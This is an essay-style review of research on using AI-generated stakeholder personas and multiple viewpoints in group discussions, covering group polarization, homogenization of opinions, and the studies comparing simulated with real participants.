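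An AI can shift a group's average opinion without making its members' opinions more alike. Suppose half the group starts at 0.3 and the other half at 0.7. If everyone hears everyone, the halves end up 0.08 apart with or without the AI, because hearing the same average opinion already brings them together. If each half hears only itself, they stay 0.40 apart without the AI but end up about 0.22 apart with it. Under these assumptions, the AI reduces variety mainly between groups that would otherwise have stayed separate.

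The audit shows that the bias exists, but the amplification depends on the simulation's equations. Real people might notice the edits, reject them or leave the platform. The simulation also represents each person's opinion as one number, so it can't show whether people know more or fewer reasons for their opinion.

### Whether a balanced set removes the anchor

A designer could reply that these problems come from one-sided text. If the owner's paragraph shifts a reader's view one way and the dishwasher's shifts it the other, the effects might cancel out. Velez and colleagues found some evidence for this earlier in their study, when they paid participants to discuss social media with an assistant that presented it either favorably or evenhandedly. The favorable version left attitudes 0.17 standard deviations more positive than the balanced one, and the difference was still 0.10 three weeks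 later.

So balance affects which way people's attitudes move. But the comparison had no control group that discussed something else, so it doesn't show whether the balanced account left people where they were or drew them toward the middle. It also didn't measure the variety of people's reasons, only their attitudes.

Even a balanced set of perspectives has to present one first. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), three simulated debaters took more right-leaning positions early on when the Republican spoke first, and more left-leaning ones when the Democrat did. The difference had mostly gone by the closing remarks. All the debaters were language models, so people may respond differently, and a person can stop reading after the first paragraph. A tool could randomize the order to cancel the bias on average across many users, but each user would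 still see one view first.

Shared omissions are harder to fix, and readers can't see them even when both sides are present. If each of five viewpoints had an independent 50% chance of leaving out a particular consideration, all five would omit it only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). But if they omit it because they share one model's tendency to leave it out, the chance could stay close to 50%. The generated comments in *DOCKET* had gaps like this, with few appeals to values and little lived experience. Using several models may not help enough, since *More Is Not More* cites research showing that different models converge on similar viewpoints.

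The viewpoints can also share a framing. Five paragraphs on the wage rise might all treat it as a choice between higher pay and more jobs. The dishwasher chooses pay, the owner chooses jobs, and the other three take positions in between. A reader could consider all five fairly and never ask whether tax credits or stronger unions would help dishwashers more. Some users of the AI-Voyager website worried about being restricted in this way. Bhat and colleagues found that writers develop the topics they are shown, which makes the worry more plausible, although the assistant in their study argued for only one side.

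Researchers don't seem to have tested whether seeing several generated viewpoints, rather than one, leaves users with more varied opinions or reasons. The closest test is Doshi and Hauser's experiment on short stories, in which people who could use one AI-generated story idea wrote stories that were more alike than those of people without AI. Offering five ideas had much the same effect. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) repeated the experiment with ideas written by varied AI personas and found no significant increase in similarity with either one idea or five.

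These results suggest that the variety of ideas matters more than the number. But the original experiment had 293 stories and the repetition only 97, and nobody randomly assigned participants to one or the other. A good story also doesn't have to portray anyone accurately. Varied personas could keep people's opinions about the minimum wage diverse by giving them different false impressions of restaurant owners.

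A direct test could adapt the design of *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026). Participants in that study talked with a balanced, opposing or reinforcing chatbot about whether economic growth can help the environment, and then discussed the question with another partner. A version for stakeholder viewpoints would need four groups. One would read nothing, one would read a single viewpoint, one would all read the same five viewpoints, and one would read five that differed from person to person. Everyone would then list the considerations they could explain, without looking at the text. Researchers would count these for each person and across each group, and check how many had appeared in the text.

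The group whose members are given different viewpoints matters because even a balanced set gives all its readers the same cues. With different selections, each person would know less about the issue, but together they would know more. They could then learn the rest from one another if they talk.

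## Adding absent stakeholders to a group discussion

Discussion lets people pool what they know, but it works less well when everyone starts on the same side. Five supporters of a minimum wage rise who discuss it may leave with more reasons to support it and no better idea of why anyone objects. Some researchers have tried to fix this by having an AI model present the views of people missing from the group.

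### Why like-minded groups become more extreme

When people who lean the same way discuss an issue, they usually end up leaning further in that direction. Psychologists call this group polarization. *The Law of Group Polarization* (Sunstein, 1999) gives the example of opponents of the minimum wage, who will probably oppose it more strongly after talking to each other.

Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie (2006), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, report an experiment with 63 people from Boulder, a mostly liberal city in Colorado, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. Groups from each city discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. Opinions within the groups also became more alike. *Deliberative distortions* (2022) points out that this is a separate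 effect, because a group can converge without becoming more extreme. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010), in *When Deliberation Produces Extremism*, found the same changes in people's anonymous opinions, so the participants weren't just saying what their group wanted to hear.

One explanation is that members hear mostly arguments for one side. Suppose each of the five supporters knows three reasons for the wage rise that the others don't, and all of them know the same reason against it, that jobs might be lost. If they share everything, each ends up with 15 reasons for the wage rise and still only one against. Their views have broadened from four considerations to 16, but only on their own side. A study that counted only the total number of considerations would not detect this imbalance.

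The other explanation is social comparison, in which people adjust their positions to match how they want to stand in the group. A member who rates the wage rise 5 out of 7 may think of herself as a strong supporter until she hears that most others rate it 6. She might then move to 6 or 7. Sunstein notes that in experiments on risk-taking, people who only learned one another's positions shifted about half as much as those who also discussed them. Some of the shift without discussion may have come from people treating others' opinions as a clue to the right answer, rather than from concern about reputation.

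Researchers have disagreed about whether both explanations are necessary. *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* defends the view that arguments alone are enough, against critics who think that comparison motivates the shift and arguments make it easier. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) found that people also become more extreme when they repeatedly state their own view, especially in groups whose members repeat one another's arguments.

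### What an added viewpoint could change

The two main explanations predict different outcomes when a group contains two opposed camps. The camps should move further apart if social comparison dominates, but closer together if arguments dominate, because each camp hears reasons it lacked. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments with 455 undergraduates in which the camps moved much closer together. Some polarization occurred too, but it was small by comparison.

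This is encouraging for the use of AI to supply missing arguments. If a model writing as a restaurant owner gives the five supporters three objections they hadn't considered, each will know 15 reasons for the wage rise and four against. That is still lopsided, but Sunstein notes that new arguments are especially likely to persuade. The undergraduates changed their views less on popular topics, probably because they had already heard most of the arguments. A persona may therefore be more useful in a discussion of building insulation than in one about the death penalty.

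A simulated owner should have less effect on social comparison. Members care what the others in the group think of them, but have little reason to care about a simulated owner's opinion. According to Sunstein, people also shift more toward a position when they find its advocate friendly and similar to themselves. The simulated owner could still help a member who has private doubts, because she can say that the owner has a point without presenting the objection as her own.

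### Invented stakeholders in a student assembly

Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, added AI-generated perspectives from absent stakeholders to a three-day assembly of 19 undergraduates, who discussed how their university should meet its climate targets. The students had volunteered and already cared about sustainability. The assembly included no university staff, local business representatives or people with little interest in the subject. At an earlier assembly, Fulay and Roy had seen students struggle to play such people themselves.

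Four small groups of students used the tool during a one-hour session in which they wrote questions for a panel of experts. For the first half hour, the students talked while the tool transcribed the conversation. GPT-4o then read the transcript and invented three people whose perspectives were missing, each with a life story. The students chose one of them, and the tool showed what that person disagreed with and what they thought the group had overlooked. It could also suggest a question the person might ask the panel.

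Students gave their highest rating, 6.16 on what appears to be a seven-point scale, to the statement that the tool sparked discussion about missing perspectives. One student said it provided "blind spots on demand". Another explained to the group that Tony, an invented small business owner, did care about climate change but "can't afford to care about it in that regard". Explaining a stakeholder's reason in this way is close to broadening, though the group still had access to Tony's text. A facilitator thought the exercise had made students more candid with one another.

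Students rated the suggested questions lower, at 5.42. Some found them too general, or said their group had already thought of them. This may be partly because the prompt told GPT-4o to keep the questions "relatively general, not too specific to the background of the stakeholder". The groups left most of the suggestions off their final lists, but two groups adapted questions about how the university's policies would affect small businesses.

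Participants also worried about relying too much on AI to understand other people. One student warned that the tool might "stifle diverse voices" if assemblies used it instead of inviting a wider range of people. That student would have preferred a list of missing points without an invented person. Others liked the life stories because they made abstract concerns feel real.

Students reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them about sustainability after the session than before the assembly (5.53 compared with 4.84). But the students had spent the rest of the day in other discussions, and Fulay and Roy don't attribute the change to the tool. The study had no comparison group, and they suggest that a future experiment could use ordinary role-play as one. They also didn't ask any business owners or university staff whether the personas represented them well.

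### A counterargument after every round

In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues point out that the personas in the student assembly arrived only after the groups had talked and were not tied to real people. So they based their own personas on a Dutch climate survey with more than 12,000 participants and introduced them during the discussion.

Groups of four chatted online for two and a half minutes at a time. The chatroom then froze for half a minute while the AI posted its message. The system worked as follows:

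1. Before the discussions, a clustering program sorted the survey participants into groups with similar backgrounds, attitudes and arguments. A language model then wrote one persona for each cluster, including its motivations, main arguments and representative quotes.
2. During a discussion, the AI compared the conversation with the list of personas and picked the one most likely to be missing.
3. It assessed the conversation from that persona's perspective, looking for concerns nobody had raised and assumptions that nobody had properly justified.
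4. It searched a collection of documents for evidence on these points. The researchers had selected the documents to include evidence for and against the policies.
5. It showed the group a card describing the persona, followed by a counterargument based on the evidence. It kept a record of what it had used so that the next round could bring in something new.

The researchers compared this with a second AI, which searched the same documents, summarized the conversation, pointed out common ground and suggested a compromise. The participants were 16 master's students in four groups, and each session had five rounds. Every group used one AI to discuss whether homeowners should have to improve their buildings' energy performance, and the other to discuss expanding offshore wind power in the North Sea.

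With the missing-persona AI, fewer students moved in the direction their group already leaned, and more kept their original position. It therefore seems to have stopped some students from following their group. Movement against the group's leaning didn't differ significantly between the two AIs.

Most groups' average opinion nevertheless became more moderate with the missing-persona AI, while two of the four groups with the common-ground AI became more extreme. This can happen even if the same number of people move against their group's leaning with each AI. Suppose one member of a four-person group moves one point against the leaning in both cases. If nobody else moves with the missing-persona AI, the average moves 0.25 points away from the extreme (1 ÷ 4). If two others move one point toward the leaning with the common-ground AI, the average moves 0.25 points toward the extreme ((2 − 1)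 ÷ 4).

The study is too small to rely on. Members of a group influence one another, so the 16 participants are closer to four independent data points. Even if all four groups had become more moderate with the same one of the two AIs, this would happen by chance one time in eight (2 × 0.5⁴). Xia and colleagues call their findings "descriptive rather than conclusive".

A larger problem is that every group used AI, so the missing-persona AI may have reduced polarization, the common-ground AI may have increased it, or both. An AI that summarizes what a one-sided group agrees on could easily strengthen that group's norm, which would make almost any alternative look good. A better experiment would add groups without AI, some talking freely and others following rules for fair discussion. *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* describes an experiment on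 whether such rules could help.

Students' ratings fit the prediction that a persona affects arguments more than social pressure. They rated the missing-persona AI 1.2 points higher than the other AI for balancing the arguments (5.17 compared with 3.98) and 0.6 points higher for reducing social comparison (4.50 compared with 3.86). They also reported a better understanding of the reasons behind other opinions, but not more respect or empathy. These ratings are impressions of an AI that openly announced what it was adding. The students wrote justifications for their opinions before and after each session, and counting the reasons for each side in those justifications would have been a more direct test of broadening.

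### Whether the AI has to play a stakeholder

In a larger study, *AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026), 221 students took part in nine online threads over four days. Some threads had only human participants, others included ordinary AI participants, and others included AI participants with personas.

| Result | People only | With ordinary AI | With persona AI |
|---|---|---|---|
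| Participants who got no reply | 63% | 27% | 21% |
| Average similarity of what people wrote | 0.40 | about 0.30 | about 0.30 |

Lower similarity means the students' contributions covered a wider range of ideas. The ordinary AI lowered similarity about as much as the personas did, so the benefit may come mostly from getting a reply. But there were only nine threads, and people's comments can also become less similar because the conversation drifts off topic. The ordinary AI asked more questions, while the persona AI more often shared made-up personal experiences.

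Questions may not be enough for a group that agrees. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, an AI only questioned people about their own thinking before they met. This led to better discussions than watching an unrelated video in groups with both supporters and opponents of a policy (d = 0.38), but the researchers found no improvement in groups without opposing views. Only 88 of the 391 groups lacked opposing views, or about 29 per condition, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in them. Still, the result makes sense, since someone has to raise an objection before a question can help people deal with it.

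Neither study tested whether the name and life story matter. To test this, researchers would have to give like-minded groups the same counterargument, once from a named restaurant owner and once without attribution.

### Deciding who is missing

Any group leaves out almost everyone, so somebody has to decide whose absence matters. Sunstein describes this as circular, because knowing which views a discussion needs seems to require already knowing a lot about the right answer, and then there would be little reason to hold the discussion. He answers that people can often tell which views are reasonable without knowing which one is correct. For example, someone unsure about the minimum wage can still see that a restaurant owner's objections deserve a hearing.

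This doesn't settle which of many reasonable stakeholders should get the available time. In the student assembly, several people and one model shared that decision, probably without the students noticing. Fulay and Roy wrote a prompt that excluded undergraduates and required at least one person with little interest in sustainability. GPT-4o then chose three people, often including a small business owner or a member of the facilities staff, and the students picked which one to hear from. Letting the students pick could bring back the original bias, since users of another debate tool chose more personas who agreed with them than who didn't.

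A survey makes the choice less arbitrary, but it favors groups large enough to form a cluster. Fishing crews have an obvious interest in North Sea wind farms, but they are a tiny part of the Dutch population. If 60 of them had answered the survey, they would have been 0.5% of the participants, and the program might have grouped them with people who dislike wind power for different reasons. The survey also can't include people outside the country. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases may affect which persona it selects.

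Chakraborty and colleagues also simulated Reddit discussions with more personas from underrepresented groups. The discussions didn't become more varied overall, but adding female personas to technology discussions drew more attention to usability and caregiving.

Whoever writes the persona's instructions also affects how much influence it has. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,947 simulated discussions in which AI agents represented invented people and divided a budget. Agents instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative pulled the result closer to what their person wanted. A designer could therefore make restaurant owners more influential by making their persona more talkative. Organizers could guard against this by publishing the prompts and letting participants, or the stakeholders themselves, propose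 other personas.

### Simulated or real participants

The student's fear of a poor substitute was reasonable, and better models wouldn't fully resolve it. A real restaurant owner can correct the group's facts, reject the whole proposal, or complain later that the group ignored her. A persona does these things for her only if the model happens to write them, and models writing public comments rarely objected outright. Fulay and Roy add that stakeholders can't control how the tool portrays them, and that a weak portrayal could make participants think less of the stakeholders' views.

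Anthis and colleagues tested how people feel about having an AI speak for them. The 746 US participants each tried three ways of contributing to a budget for AI safety and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 10.

| How the person took part | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Spoke in a discussion with AI agents | 7.6 |
| Gave an interview to an agent, which then spoke for them | 6.9 |
| Gave an interview to a single AI, which decided alone | 6.1 |

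People generally agreed that their agent had represented their opinions accurately, and differences in perceived accuracy explained almost none of the gap between the first two rows. So people seem to value speaking for themselves for some other reason, and making the agents more accurate might not close the gap. But the gap was fairly small (d = 0.24), and participants rated the two processes about equally fair. None of them talked with other people in the study, and when asked to compare an agent with a discussion among humans, they split evenly.

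These agents had at least interviewed the people they represented, whereas nobody interviewed Tony. Even so, Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify people's input, not replace it, partly because someone who isn't present can't reconsider her own view. Participants' budgets changed slightly more when they spoke themselves (15.4 percentage points) than when an agent spoke for them (13.9).

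A later abstract of *The Empty Chair* similarly describes the assembly tool's personas as something to "complement rather than replace genuine participation". Fulay and Roy recommend presenting them as a way to start a discussion, and suggest basing future versions on real community input. When a meeting has already begun without any business owners, participants usually can't bring one in, so hearing objections from Tony, the simulated owner, is probably better than hearing none.

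This reply is less convincing for an organizer who is still deciding whom to invite. Recruiting a varied group takes money and effort, and a free stand-in makes it easier to skip recruiting, a risk that Fulay and Roy recognize. Recruitment is also the better-established remedy. Sunstein notes that in deliberative opinion polls, which bring together varied groups and give them balanced materials, people didn't systematically become more extreme. An organizer could run the tool on a planning meeting a few weeks before the discussion and use the three profiles to decide what kinds of people to invite.
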